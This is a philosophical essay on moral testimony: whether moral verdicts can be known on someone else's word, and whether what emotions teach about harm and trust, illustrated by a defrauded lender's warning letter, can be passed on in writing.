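# Moral testimony and whether what emotions teach about right and wrong can be passed on in words

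## What is moral testimony, and what is in dispute about it?

Moral testimony is the act of telling someone, in speech or writing, that something is right, wrong, good or bad. Philosophers have argued for about two decades over whether people may form moral beliefs by trusting such statements, as they trust statements about train times or the weather. People learn some of what they know about harm and trust by feeling pain, guilt or betrayal, so the dispute also bears on how much of that knowledge they can pass on in words to someone who has not had those feelings.

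Guy Fletcher's *Moral Testimony* (2016) starts with a pair of cases. A man on holiday has tickets to a boxing match but does not know where the stadium is. A friend tells him that it is on 21st Street, and he sets off. Before they part, she asks what he is going to see. When he says boxing, she tells him that watching boxing is morally wrong. He thinks she is reliable, so he believes that too and goes back to his hotel.

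The first exchange is unremarkable. The friend knows the town and he does not, and checking the streets himself would take time and add little to her answer. In the second exchange he trusts her just as much, but it seems he should ask her why. Fletcher illustrates the difference with two replies. "It's on 21st street. Ruth told me" is a good answer to a question about the stadium. "It's wrong to watch boxing. Ruth told me" sounds like a joke, or like a roundabout report of what Ruth thinks. Fletcher concedes that part of the oddness might be conversational, since a listener expects to hear what makes boxing wrong. It might also come from doubt that anyone is an expert on such things.

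The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes testimony, in its basic form, as a speaker's saying, telling or asserting something. In *Moral Testimony*, Alison Hills (2013) uses "defer" to mean that a hearer bases his judgement solely on the speaker's. Taking advice and weighing it critically is different, and Hills reports no dispute about it.

### Pure and direct deference

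Much of our reliance on other people in moral matters is uncontroversial. Someone wondering whether to eat meat can take another person's word on how farm animals live and die, and someone wondering about the death penalty can do the same on whether it deters crime or how many prisoners later turn out to be innocent. Fletcher sets these cases aside by drawing two distinctions, one about what the speaker says and one about what the hearer does with it.

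Testimony has impure content when it states an ordinary fact that matters morally, or gives such a fact as the ground for a moral claim. "Animals raised in cages experience pain" and "capital punishment is morally wrong because it fails to deter" are both impure. Testimony has pure content when it states the moral claim with no ground attached, as in "stealing is wrong". Fletcher keeps to thin words such as "wrong" and "good". A word like "cruel" seems to both describe and condemn an act, and philosophers disagree about whether one can separate the description from the condemnation.

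A hearer relies on testimony directly when he forms the moral judgement solely because the speaker said so, and indirectly when the speaker's word is only part of his basis. In Fletcher's example of indirect reliance, two people believe that eating fish is wrong if fish feel pain when caught or killed, and one of them is an expert on which creatures feel pain. The expert says "eating fish is wrong". The non-expert infers that fish must feel pain, and concludes for herself that eating them is wrong because of the pain. The testimony she heard was pure, but she used it as evidence about fish, and this doesn't seem odd.

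People make such inferences easily, which spoils many of the examples philosophers have used. Philip Nickel, who thinks that moral deference is a problem, described a man whose friend, addicted to heroin and alcohol, asks for a loan to pay the rent. The money may spare the friend a crisis that would force him to face his addiction. Unable to decide, the man asks his mother, who says he ought to promise to lend the money once the friend has his life together. Fletcher finds nothing wrong with taking her advice, and he seems to be right. Mother and son probably agree about what matters morally, so the son can infer from her verdict what she expects the friend to do with the money. Fletcher adds, half in jest, that a verdict from a known hedonistic utilitarian (someone who holds that only the balance of pleasure over pain counts) is equivalent to a report about net pleasure.

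Only pure, direct deference tests whether a hearer may rely on another person's moral word alone. In the other cases, the hearer either has reasons of his own or relies on the speaker for ordinary facts, which all sides allow. Fletcher offers two cases that he thinks involve only pure, direct deference. In one, a friend says "my cousin did something immoral" and someone interrupts her before she can say what. The hearer, who knows nothing about the cousin, believes that the cousin did wrong. In the other, which comes from the philosopher Sarah McGrath, a person has all the facts about the death penalty that the speaker has, has thought hard, and finds it permissible or cannot decide. He then judges it impermissible solely because the speaker says it is.

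### The asymmetry claim

McGrath's "datum" is that pure moral deference seems more problematic than pure deference in many other domains. Fletcher calls this claim "asymmetry" and distinguishes it from the simpler claim that moral deference seems problematic, because deference may also seem problematic outside morality. For example, it is also odd to say "This painting is beautiful. Ruth told me", or to believe on a doctor's word, with no reason given, that one would be better off giving up athletic achievement for somewhat better health. Most of the literature contrasts moral deference with deference on ordinary factual matters, such as where the stadium is.

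If there are moral facts, and some people know more of them than others do, we would expect deferring to others about morality to be as routine as asking for directions. McGrath thinks the asymmetry between the two casts at least some initial doubt on whether there are moral facts. Other philosophers look for an explanation of the asymmetry that is compatible with moral facts.

This debate starts from philosophers' intuitions, and two survey researchers have tested whether other people share them. In *Why don't we trust moral testimony?*, James Andow (2019) surveyed 301 people online. Some judged whether a person knows that a painting is large, and others judged whether a person knows that an action is immoral. In each case, the person's opinion rested solely on a friend's word or solely on first-hand experience. Participants answered on a sliding scale with zero in the middle. For the painting,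 the average score was 47 for the friend's word and 46 for first-hand experience. For the immoral action, it was minus 22 for the friend's word and 37 for first-hand experience.

The pattern was less clear when Andow asked whether relying on the source was legitimate. People again rated moral testimony lower than testimony about size, but they also rated first-hand moral experience lower, and the extra penalty for testimony was not statistically significant. Andow also did not ask what people took "firsthand experience" that an action is immoral to mean. It might mean watching the action, thinking about it or being its victim.

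Shannon Brick (2024), in *Deference to Moral Testimony and (In)Authenticity*, asked people how they felt about Hills's character Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat but has come to see that it raises moral issues. A trustworthy friend tells her that eating meat is wrong. She becomes a vegetarian, in one version because she thinks the matter through and agrees, and in the other because she takes her friend's word. Among 451 people, Eleanor averaged 3.60 on a five-point scale when she thought it through and 2.86 when she deferred. In a second survey, of about 900 people and on a seven-point scale, she scored 4.81 and 4.11 respectively. That survey also had a version in which Eleanor wants to know how to cook meat well, and there she scored 4.94 whether she looked into the matter or just believed her friend.

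So the asymmetry does appear outside philosophy, though in a mild form. Four was the neutral point on Brick's longer scale, so people were lukewarm about the deferring Eleanor and did not condemn her. The stories also differ in more than their topic. The Eleanor who defers about morality asks her friend "rather than thinking further", while the Eleanor who defers about cooking just talks to hers. People may therefore have disapproved partly because she avoided thinking, and not only because the question was moral. Brick also warns that her range of scenarios was narrow.

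### Pessimists and optimists

Pessimists hold that relying on moral testimony has a special fault. Optimists deny this and hold that moral testimony is unproblematic to the extent that other testimony is, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony*. Brick counts Nickel, Hills, McGrath and Fletcher among the pessimists, and Paulina Sliwa, Daniel Groll and Jason Decker among the optimists.

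The two sides are closer than their labels suggest. Hills reports wide agreement that children may defer to others on moral questions, and perhaps some adults with poor judgement too. Her example of such an adult is Peter, a character from the philosopher Karen Jones. Peter sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at spotting all but the crudest cases. Jones thinks he should believe the women he knows when they tell him that a man is sexist, even if he cannot see why. Iskra Fileva defends a moderate pessimism in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance* (2022). She thinks there is a presumption against letting someone else do one's moral reasoning, though good reasons can overturn it, and that there is no such presumption for ordinary factual matters.

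Optimists reply that the famous examples mislead. Someone who has to be told that burning cats for fun is wrong already has a defect, as does someone who believes that two and two make four only because he heard it. On this account, the problem is what the person failed to know beforehand, not testimony or morality in particular. Fileva answers that she can let a companion work out a restaurant tip for convenience, even though she could do it herself, but nobody may hand over a moral question so lightly. Her answer shows that ignorance cannot be the whole explanation for those who share her reaction to the case, though a determined optimist will not share it. Erich Matthew Jones (2025) goes furthest, arguing in *Could Testimony Be the Sole Source of Justification for Moral Belief?* that philosophers should take seriously the thesis that all justification for moral belief is founded on testimony.

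Pessimists also disagree about what is wrong with moral testimony, and Robert Hopkins supplied the usual way of sorting their views. Some hold that moral testimony cannot make knowledge available to the hearer, however good the speaker, which Hopkins calls unavailability. Others hold that the knowledge is available but a further norm forbids the hearer to use it, which he calls unusability. Hopkins (2011), in *How to be a Pessimist about Aesthetic Testimony*, later applies the division to judgements of beauty and artistic merit. Suppose a friend says that a film is excellent. On the first view, her remark cannot give her listener knowledge that it is. On the second, it can, but he has no right to the belief until he has seen the film.

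Unusability asks people to turn down knowledge, which may seem perverse, but Hopkins points out that experts do this routinely. A historian may think a colleague's judgement is better than her own and accept that his word on a central question in her field offers her knowledge. She still works through the question before believing him, because settling such questions is her job. The example shows that the position is coherent, but not that every adult has the same relation to morality that a historian has to her field.

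The two kinds of pessimism have very different implications for learning from words. If unavailability is true, someone who reads another person's bare moral conclusions gains no moral knowledge from them. If the problem is only unusability, the reader may be able to know everything those conclusions state, and the objection is that he shouldn't rely on them. The most popular explanation of the problem, that a person who defers does not grasp why the act is wrong, is a form of unusability. Fletcher's explanation, that moral feelings are hard to form on someone's say-so, is closer to unavailability.

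### What a reader might get

To know something is, roughly, to have a true belief about it that rests on a sound basis, not a lucky guess. Moral understanding is grasping why a moral claim is true, not only that it is true. Affect covers felt states that are positive or negative, such as emotions, pain and pleasure. Affect and moral judgement do not always occur together. In Fileva's example, a person judges, for good reasons, that a calamity in a distant country is morally bad, but feels no distress about it.

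The remaining two terms describe how someone comes to know a thing. Knowledge by acquaintance comes from experiencing it directly, and knowledge by description comes from learning truths about it from others. A patient who has had kidney stones knows the pain by acquaintance. A medical student who has only read about the pain knows it by description, and may know much more than the patient about its causes.

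Suppose a woman lent her savings to an old friend and found out that he had never meant to repay her. She writes down what happened and what it was like. Her account goes beyond pure testimony because it gives both the verdict, the bare conclusion that he wronged her, and the grounds, the facts that make the verdict true. So even a sound objection to bare moral say-so would not apply to most of her account. It is less clear that her readers also get the weight of the wrong, meaning how serious it was compared with others, or the power of recognition, which would let them spot the next such friend before anyone has labelled him. She may have both because she felt the betrayal. If a person learned something about harm or trust by feeling it and then wrote it down, what does a reader who has not felt it get?

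## What do emotions teach about harm and trust?

Philosophers disagree about what people gain from having a feeling, and what a reader misses depends on the answer. Some think that when a friend cheats a woman who lent to him, her anger is how she comes to know that he wronged her. Others think she knows it in some other way, and her anger at most makes her look harder at what he did.

### Sentimentalism and rationalism

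The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014) introduces the dispute with a story from the primatologist Frans de Waal. J. is a handyman in a French seaside town. A neighbour he barely knew kept asking him how to put a skylight in a roof, and J. ended up spending a whole day doing the job more or less alone. The neighbour's wife cooked lunch and ate it with her husband without offering J. any. The work would normally have cost more than 600 euros, but J. asked for nothing. A few days later the neighbour suggested that they take a scuba diving course together, saying it would be fun. The course cost about 150 euros, and J. saw a chance for the man to return the favour. He said he would love to go but didn't have the money, and the neighbour went without him.

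Most people who read this feel some hostility towards the neighbour and think he treated J. badly. Sentimentalists hold that such feelings are central to morality, but they mean different things by that. Some say that feelings cause moral thoughts, some that moral thoughts partly consist of feelings, and some that moral facts depend on how people feel. One can reject all of these and still accept sentimentalism about moral knowledge, the view that emotions are a basic source of moral knowledge or understanding. On this view, our justification for believing that the neighbour behaved badly ultimately rests on an emotional response such as indignation.

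Rationalists about moral knowledge think that it ultimately comes from reason. A person works out general principles by thinking, then applies them to the ordinary facts she observes. She might hold that anyone who accepts a large favour owes something back, notice that a neighbour accepted one and gave nothing in return, and conclude that he behaved badly. She learns from experience what the neighbour did, but the moral part of her knowledge doesn't depend on experience. This should encourage someone who hopes to pass on moral knowledge in writing, since principles and facts are both easy to put into words.

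Psychology has not settled what emotions teach about harm and trust. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt holds that quick feelings cause most moral judgements, partly because people who condemn a harmless case of sibling incest often can't say why. The philosopher Daniel Jacobson replies that they do give reasons, such as that it is unnatural, and that they may be responding to real emotional risks they can't put into words on the spot. Even if Haidt is right about what usually causes moral judgements, a feeling could cause a judgement without being evidence for it.

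### Hutton's argument that moral experiences are emotions

In *Moral Experience* (2022), James Hutton looks for people who form a new moral belief that neither inference nor reflection on principles seems to explain, and asks what state of mind the belief came from.

His main case, which he takes from the philosopher Richard Werner, is Fred, a committed utilitarian who judges acts only by the overall good and bad they produce. Fred knows the objection that his theory would sometimes permit slavery, and after thinking about it he has decided that in a few rare cases the good would outweigh slavery's terrible harm. Then he watches *Roots*, a 1977 television drama about slavery, and gives up utilitarianism, because slavery is obviously wrong and his theory allows it. He can't have inferred this from his earlier beliefs, which supported the opposite conclusion. He is also unlikely to have overlooked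 the relevant principle, since he had already thought hard about this question.

Fred, like most viewers, would have felt horror and anguish. Hutton then changes the case. Barney has Fred's beliefs, watches the same programme and understands what the characters think and feel, but he can't share other people's emotions and feels nothing. Hutton expects Barney to remain a utilitarian, and cites evidence that people with this deficit mostly judge by rules they have learned. Wilma has ordinary emotions but reads the novel behind the programme instead of watching it. She feels the same horror and reaches the same conclusion as Fred. So the change of mind occurs only with the emotion, whether or not the person sees the programme. Hutton thinks the simplest explanation is that the moral experience is the emotion.

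Hutton argues mainly against a rival theory that people literally perceive wrongness, as they perceive shapes. Wilma is a problem for that theory because all she sees is print. Its defenders could say that her horror causes a further perception of wrongness, but Hutton answers that there is no evidence for this extra step and nothing left for it to explain. He makes the same point with Pius, a man who condemns unmarried couples until he grows fond of a couple next door. Hutton thinks Pius would change his mind even if his neighbours never went out and the friendship grew entirely through letters.

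On Hutton's sentimentalist view, a person can gain moral knowledge from an emotion without having been at the scene, as long as she feels it. The view implies that a reader who feels nothing can't learn from the page in the way Wilma did.

Hutton's argument rests on imagined people, and much of it depends on Barney. In *Are emotions necessary and sufficient for moral judgement*, Eggers (2022) reviewed the findings on psychopathy, brain damage and disgust that other sentimentalists rely on, and found no compelling evidence that emotions are necessary or sufficient for moral judgement. Hutton's claim is narrower than the one Eggers attacks, since Hutton accepts that people like Barney can learn by reasoning or testimony that hurting animals is wrong. But he still needs emotion to be necessary for Fred's kind of discovery, and his evidence about people like Barney comes from the field Eggers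 reviewed.

Some people also seem to make moral discoveries without emotion. Hutton imagines a teacher, Mr Jaded, who spots every instance of rudeness in his classroom. He can't state any principle that covers them all, and after years in the job he no longer feels anything about the rudeness. Hutton offers two explanations. Mr Jaded may have emotions that he doesn't notice. When experimenters flash an emotive picture for about 25 milliseconds and then cover it with a neutral one, people may frown and sweat while reporting no feeling, and these hidden reactions can change how much they think a drink is worth. Alternatively, Mr Jaded may be making inferences, either by applying principles he can't articulate or by comparing each new pupil with ones who annoyed him long ago.

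The appeal to inference creates a problem, because if Mr Jaded can reason from principles he can't state, a rationalist can say the same about Fred. Nicholas Sturgeon does think Fred must have held anti-utilitarian principles all along without realising it. Hutton finds this uncharitable, and points out that Fred can state his principles and that they favour utilitarianism. But someone who can state some of his principles may well have others he can't. I think Hutton makes it believable that emotions can lead to moral knowledge, but doesn't rule out the rationalist explanation. And if Mr Jaded really is comparing new cases with old ones, someone can go on recognising a wrong long after the feeling has gone.

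### Can unreliable emotions give knowledge?

Critics of sentimentalism object that emotions are wrong too often. Hutton calls an emotion fitting when its object really has the relevant quality. Guilt is fitting if the person did something wrong and was to blame for it, and indignation is fitting if the act was wrongful. We all have plenty of unfitting emotions. Someone who grew up in a homophobic society may feel indignant when he sees two men kiss. A hangover, an irritating noise and perhaps even a bad smell can make people quicker to condemn, though Hutton treats those findings as provisional because so many results in social psychology have failed to replicate. Anyone who trusted all her emotions would believe a lot of falsehoods, so trusting them this way doesn't produce knowledge.

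Hutton (2025), in *Unreliable emotions and ethical knowledge*, accepts all this but replies that the habit can be reliable even though the emotions are not. His argument relies on defeaters, which are signs that lead a person to withhold a belief she would otherwise have formed. He starts with an example about eyesight. Amina and Saira each have 500 visual experiences by day, when they see correctly 99 per cent of the time, and 500 by night, when they see correctly 50 per cent of the time. Amina believes everything she sees, so 745 of her 1,000 beliefs are true. Saira withholds judgement at night, so she forms only 500 beliefs, of which 495 are true. This makes her 99 per cent reliable, although her eyesight is no better than Amina's.

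Hutton then supposes that Amina has 1,000 ethical emotions, of which 800 are fitting. She feels embarrassed or uneasy about 200 of the 1,000, and 160 of those 200 are unfitting. If she withholds judgement whenever she feels this way, she forms 760 true beliefs and 40 false ones, which raises her reliability from 80 to 95 per cent. If she also withholds judgement whenever she feels doubt, she forms 752 true beliefs and 8 false ones, which raises it to 98.9 per cent. Hutton adds three more warning signs: a mood she can't make sense of, a clash with her settled beliefs, and disagreement from other people.

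The sums are right, but Hutton chose the figures to show how the mechanism works rather than measuring anyone, and the results depend heavily on them. Unease and doubt each miss 40 of Amina's 200 unfitting emotions, but together they miss only 8, a fifth of a fifth, as we would expect if the two signs failed independently. If doubt missed the same 40 emotions as unease, it would catch nothing new and she would stay at about 95 per cent. If unease accompanied only 40 of the unfitting emotions instead of 160, holding back would take her from 80 to just 83 per cent. Hutton openly assumes independence when he brings in a second person. If each of two people has a 95 per cent chance of sensing that something is off, he puts the chance that at least one of them does at 99.75 per cent.

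These signs will tend to fail together when the fault lies in a person's upbringing. The man who is indignant at the kiss may feel no shame or doubt about his indignation, since it fits his other beliefs and his friends share it. Hutton suggests that roughly accurate moral beliefs help people discard bad emotions and so improve their beliefs, but if those beliefs are bad enough to begin with, the same process would entrench the errors. He concedes that people whose emotions are badly misguided can't gain knowledge in this way. Average accuracy can also mislead, because someone could be right 95 per cent of the time overall and wrong nearly every time about one group of people.

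Harrison (2021), in *Affective justification*, objects that reliability isn't enough for justification. She uses a familiar example from the theory of knowledge, a clairvoyant whose hunches are always right but who has no reason to trust them. Many philosophers think the clairvoyant's beliefs are unjustified. The example seems less damaging to Hutton than to a cruder reliabilist, because Hutton's Amina monitors her emotions and has some skill in telling which to trust. Harrison herself proposes something similar, that emotions justify beliefs through competences people have learned.

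So the unreliability of emotions does not rule out emotional knowledge, though it is unclear how many people have the necessary skill. Readers face an extra difficulty because most of the warning signs are private. The writer may know that she was hungover, or that she felt faintly ashamed of her anger, but someone who has only her conclusion can't tell whether she checked for such signs.

### Emotions as guides to attention

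Michael Brady thinks that emotions help us in a different way, by making us look for reasons. According to John Monteleone's review of Brady's 2013 book, *Emotional Insight*, Brady holds that an emotion begins with a fast, crude appraisal. It will then "capture and consume" the person's attention, so that he keeps looking for evidence of whether the appraisal was right. A man who is afraid of a lion notices its claws and teeth, which are his reasons for thinking it dangerous. Until he notices them, his fear can stand in for a reason, but afterwards it adds no further support. The benefit of the emotion is that he comes to understand why the lion is dangerous. In an earlier essay, *Virtue, emotion and attention*, Brady argues that our primary capacity for recognising value is not emotional.

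If Brady is right, people should be able to pass on moral learning in writing rather well. The writer can put down the reasons her anger led her to, and a reader who takes them in has what the anger was useful for finding. The reader might need more discipline to stay focused on those reasons, but she would have all the evidence the writer had.

Hutton (2023) argues in *What Attentional Moral Perception Cannot Do but Emotions Can* that attention to the facts is not enough. He is responding to Jonna Vance and Preston Werner, who hold that people's perceptual attention tends to go to morally relevant features, but his argument bears on Brady too. Hutton's example is Leo Tolstoy, who as a young man believed that capital punishment could be justified if it served progress. Then, at an execution in Paris, he saw heads part from bodies and heard them thump into the box, and he concluded that no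 theory of progress could justify it. Tolstoy already knew what a guillotine does, and if a friend had mentioned the thump during an argument about progress, it would not have counted as an objection. Hutton concludes that horror supplied something that the facts did not. He adds that hardly any moral conclusion follows from non-moral facts alone, so a person who attends only to such facts still needs some other way to become aware that the act is wrong.

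Brady could reply that understanding, as he defines it, is a grasp of the connections between truths, and that someone can know every relevant truth for years before he sees how they bear on his theory. Tolstoy's horror may have kept his attention on the execution until he saw how what he already knew bore on his own theory. Both accounts predict that Tolstoy would change his mind. They disagree only about what a man would conclude if he attended just as closely and for just as long but felt no horror, and we can't settle that from Tolstoy's memoir.

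Monteleone raises a different worry, that the attention may serve something other than the truth. A dangerous driver who gets honked at will often get angry and then find reasons to blame the person who honked. Angry people are good at finding evidence of wrongdoing, but they also see it where there is none. Monteleone accepts that emotions can lead to understanding in someone who already wants to understand, but he doubts that they naturally aim at it. If he is right, someone who isn't angry needs to check the reasons an angry person writes down.

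### Trust and reading people

Trust is a difficult case for Hutton's reply, because people who trust someone tend not to have the doubts that would warn them. Karen Jones, the philosopher who invented Peter, explains why in *Trust as an Affective Attitude* (1996). She argues that when we trust someone, we are optimistic that his goodwill and competence will extend to the matter in which we depend on him, and we expect him to be moved directly and favourably by the thought that we are counting on him. She thinks this optimism is more an affective attitude than a belief, a way of seeing the person that affects what we notice about him and which explanations of his conduct we take seriously.

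Suppose a borrower misses his first repayment and blames the bank. A lender who trusts him thinks about how slow banks are. A lender who distrusts him wonders whether he ever sent the money. Both have heard the same excuse, and both may be reasoning sensibly from what comes to mind. This explains why trust can resist evidence and why people can't start trusting someone just because they would gain by it. It also suggests that a betrayed person learns more than a new fact about one man. She may come to see late payments and ready excuses differently in general. If so, telling someone that a man is dishonest could change what she believes about him without changing how she sees his behaviour.

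This way of seeing can be wrong in either direction. In an example of Hutton's, a backpacker called Lixin feels ill at ease with everyone after a run of muggings, tricks and rudeness in a foreign country. When a hostel roommate does something ambiguous, Lixin suspects him. His unease makes him a better judge of people if the place really is full of thieves and a worse one if he has just been unlucky, but it will feel equally reasonable to him in both cases. A lender who has been betrayed once has even less evidence to go on than Lixin.

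### The lender's letter

A person who feels betrayed may gain six different things: a verdict, the grounds for it, a sense of its weight, the power of recognition, knowledge of what the harm is like, and a motivation to act. The list is an analytic device, drawn up here to separate things that people usually acquire together, and not a finding from psychology or a standard division in philosophy. It is easiest to apply to an actual piece of writing. Let the woman who lent her savings be Helen, and the old friend who never meant to repay her be Martin. Helen hears that he has now approached a friend of hers, and writes:

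> Dear Joan,
>
> I hear Martin has asked you for a loan. Please don't give him one. In March I lent him £9,000, which was nearly all I had. He said it was for his daughter's operation. There was no operation, and he had told the same story to two other people, who never saw their money again. What he did to me was wrong. It was worse than the burglary. The burglars didn't know me.
>
> Watch how he does it. He won't name a sum. He'll ask after your mother, let you make the offer and then look embarrassed. I felt sick for weeks after I found out, and I still go back over twenty years of conversations wondering which ones were real.
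>
> Helen

| What Helen may have gained | What it is in this case | Does it stand on the page? |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Martin wronged her | Yes |
| Grounds | The invented operation and the two earlier loans | Yes |
| Weight | How serious the wrong was | In part: one comparison, with a reason |
| Recognition | Being able to spot the next such borrower | In part: a few signs of one man's method |
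| What the harm is like | The sickness, and the doubt about twenty years of friendship | No: only a description of it |
| Motivation | An urge to keep clear of him and to warn others | No: only a request |

Hutton and Brady would disagree about how Helen reached her verdict. Hutton would say that her indignation may itself have been the basis for it. Brady would say that the indignation led her to ask questions until she found the two other lenders, and that their existence justifies her verdict. Either way, Joan gets the grounds and can check them. If the hospital had in fact cancelled a real operation, Helen's anger would be at least partly unfitting, and Joan is in a better position than Helen to notice that.

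The seriousness of a wrong is harder to pass on. Strength of feeling is a poor measure of it because, as David Hume observed, people sympathise more with those close to them and have to correct for this. Helen's comparison avoids some of that bias because both wrongs happened to her. Joan can repeat that the fraud was worse than the burglary. But if someone asked whether the fraud was also worse than an unfair dismissal, Helen might simply know, while Joan would have to work it out from Helen's one remark about the burglars or from her own experience.

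The signs Helen lists would identify Martin, and perhaps someone who works as he does, but not a borrower who says right away how much he wants and never mentions anyone's mother. If Jones is right about trust, Joan might miss the signs even in Martin, because she likes him. When he looks embarrassed, she may see a proud man who hates asking, and remember Helen's warning only as something Helen wrote when she was very upset.

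Helen's description of her sickness will mean more to Joan if Joan has lost a friend in a similar way, because she can fill it in from memory. It is also disputed whether a reader without such memories lacks moral knowledge or only acquaintance with a feeling. Even if the letter conveys everything else, it may fail to motivate Joan. She could believe every line, agree that Martin did something terrible, and still lend him the money because he is sitting in her kitchen and it is awkward to refuse.

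## Can a moral verdict be known on someone else's word?

Joan knows the whole story of the loan from Helen's letter, but suppose she can't decide whether Helen was wrong to warn people about Martin behind his back. She asks Anna, a friend whose judgement she trusts, and Anna says it was wrong. Anna gives no reasons and knows no facts that Joan doesn't. If Anna is right and Joan believes her, does Joan now know that Helen acted wrongly?

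### McGrath's puzzle

Moral deference seems more problematic than deference about streets or physics, which is a puzzle for anyone who believes in moral facts. Sarah McGrath raised this puzzle in *The puzzle of pure moral deference* (2009) and returned to it in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011).

In *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, McGrath gave several examples. A driver feels sure that he should turn right, but turns left because his wife has a better sense of direction. Nobody finds this strange. Another man has looked at all the information about factory farming and thinks it is fine to eat meat. He becomes a vegetarian because his wife says it is wrong, and he gives that as his reason when people ask. McGrath also imagines someone who falls asleep in a lecture by the philosopher Peter Singer, wakes up to hear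 that he owes as much to distant strangers as to the people close to him, and writes this down as something he has learned. She finds this odd, although she accepts from physicists that there is really no up or down, which is just as counterintuitive.

If moral opinions were like tastes, the puzzle about moral deference would disappear. When a dish tastes bad to you, a friend's word that it is delicious doesn't make it sensible for you to like it. But McGrath thinks that moral questions have objective answers, so she looks for an explanation compatible with that view. According to Fritz, in *What Pessimism about Moral Deference Means for Disagreement*, she tentatively explains the puzzle by the deferring person's lack of moral understanding.

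Fritz reports McGrath's reply to the alternative view that asking is a kind of laziness because anyone competent can work out moral truths. If this means that every competent person can reach the important moral truths unaided, it is hard to believe, given how much sincere and thoughtful people disagree. If it means only that the answers are within reach in some weaker sense, the same is true of very long addition sums, and nobody minds trusting someone else's addition.

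McGrath also notices that ordinary deference can look odd. If two people are looking out of the same window, it is strange for one to ask the other what the weather is like and take her word for it. It is also strange for a mathematician to defer to a colleague she considers no better than herself. Davia and Palmira (2015), in *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, explain the whole puzzle this way. They argue that moral deference looks suspicious because deferring to an epistemic peer, someone no better placed to know than oneself, looks suspicious on any subject.

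If Davia and Palmira are right, the suspicion should fade when the speaker is clearly better placed, and sometimes it does. McGrath sees nothing odd in a person in a quarrel asking someone else which side is being unfair. She credits Montaigne with the advice to ask a passing stranger. The stranger doesn't need to be wise, only to have no stake in the quarrel. The vegetarian's case is different because nothing in the story suggests that his wife is the better judge. But many pessimists still object when everyone agrees that the speaker is more reliable, so Davia and Palmira's explanation probably doesn't account for all the unease.

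Brick counts McGrath among the pessimists, but McGrath agrees with the optimists about knowledge. She told Pierson and Gibert that people can get both knowledge and justified belief from moral deference, just as they can from other kinds of deference. Phillips (2020), reviewing her book *Moral Knowledge*, quotes her working hypothesis that people can acquire moral knowledge in any of the ways they acquire ordinary empirical knowledge. According to McGrath (2023), a person who defers falls short of an ideal of moral agency, which is to do the right thing for the reasons that make it right.

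### Driver on autonomy and expertise

In 2006 Julia Driver compared moral experts with experts on art. People seem readier to accept authorities on paintings than authorities on right and wrong, which is surprising, because they usually think morality is more objective than beauty. Autonomy can't explain the difference. People may think morality requires each person to make her own judgements, but Driver points out that a borrowed opinion of a painting raises the same worry.

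Fileva cites Driver for the view that deference is bad because it undermines autonomy, but Driver's own conclusion is more guarded. She suggests that the asymmetry may have two other sources. Qualifying as a moral expert is harder than qualifying as an expert on art, and accepting someone else's moral judgement is more serious, because people regard moral norms as more binding.

Neither suggestion implies that Joan can't learn from Anna. If moral experts are rare, Anna is less likely to be one, but she may still be one. If the matter is serious, Joan has reason to want more evidence before she acts, as a patient might want a second opinion before an operation but not before taking an aspirin. She would then need better testimony, which she could get by asking someone else as well.

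Autonomy is also hard to define in a way that rules out deference, and Fritz considers some attempts. If a person is autonomous when she freely decides what to believe, she can freely decide to believe what Anna says. If her beliefs are authentic when their contents seem true to her, a churchgoer has authentic beliefs if everything his pastor says immediately seems obviously true to him, and he is at least as worrying as Joan. A philosopher could say that beliefs should express a person's "true self", but would then have to explain what that is and why deference keeps beliefs from expressing it.

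Even if autonomy is valuable, other considerations may outweigh it. Williamson (2022), in *Unexceptional Moral Knowledge*, imagines a person who is called spineless for deferring. She might reply that her decision will affect other people, and that she owes it to them to get it right, which matters more than her independence. This answer is persuasive when she has to act and someone else knows better. It is weaker when she has plenty of time and nothing depends on her opinion, as with Joan, who only wants to know what to think of Helen.

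### Is moral testimony different from other testimony?

Epistemologists use "warrant" to mean whatever makes a true belief knowledge rather than a lucky guess. In *Against epistemic pessimism about moral testimony* (2019), Paddy McShane defends what she calls the No Difference Thesis, which holds that moral testimony does not differ in principle from other testimony in how it passes on warrant.

McShane's main argument is that all the major theories of testimony support the thesis. These theories divide into two camps. Reductionists think a hearer's warrant comes from her other evidence that the speaker is reliable, such as the speaker's record. Non-reductionists think a hearer may believe what she is told unless she has reason to doubt it. Neither condition restricts what the testimony can be about. If Joan has good evidence that Anna judges well, she meets the reductionist's condition,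 and if she has no reason to doubt Anna, she meets the non-reductionist's. Someone who thinks morality is an exception has to say what else Joan needs. McShane considers five attempts by pessimists to undermine the thesis and concludes that none succeeds.

The argument is good but limited, because a difference in practice could matter as much as a difference in principle. On both theories, Joan can learn from a reliable judge whom she has good reason to trust. Neither theory specifies how many such people there are or whether she can identify them.

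Reisner and Van Weelden (2015), in *Moral Reasons for Moral Beliefs*, remove that difficulty by defining a moral expert as someone whose every moral belief is significantly more likely to be true than a non-expert's. In their example, Gillian runs aground on an island where the inhabitants are at war with one another and with visitors. She meets an inhabitant who may or may not mean her harm, and she can get away safely only by shooting him with a harpoon gun. She wants to do what is right but has no time to think. She could carry a device that shows her what a known moral expert believes about each situation. Or she could take a pill that speeds up her reasoning, so that she immediately reaches the conclusions she would have reached after careful thought.

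The pill lets Gillian think for herself but makes her more likely to be wrong about whom she may kill. Reisner and Van Weelden argue that the expert's testimony is good evidence, so anyone who tells her to ignore it must be appealing to reasons for belief other than evidence. Their argument seems right about this case, and it is a serious problem for anyone who thinks an expert's moral testimony counts for nothing. But a pessimist who holds only that there is some reason not to defer can agree that Gillian should take the device.

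Williamson gives less artificial examples. A colleague says she saw a job candidate behave in a morally obnoxious way but can't say what he did because of confidentiality. Many people would believe her. Her hearers depend on her for the facts as well as the moral judgement, so Williamson adds a purer case. A man describes his moral problem in full and asks what he ought to do, because he is afraid that self-interest will distort his own answer. He has already decided to accept whatever his adviser says. They both have the same facts, and he trusts the adviser as someone with nothing to gain, not as a sage.

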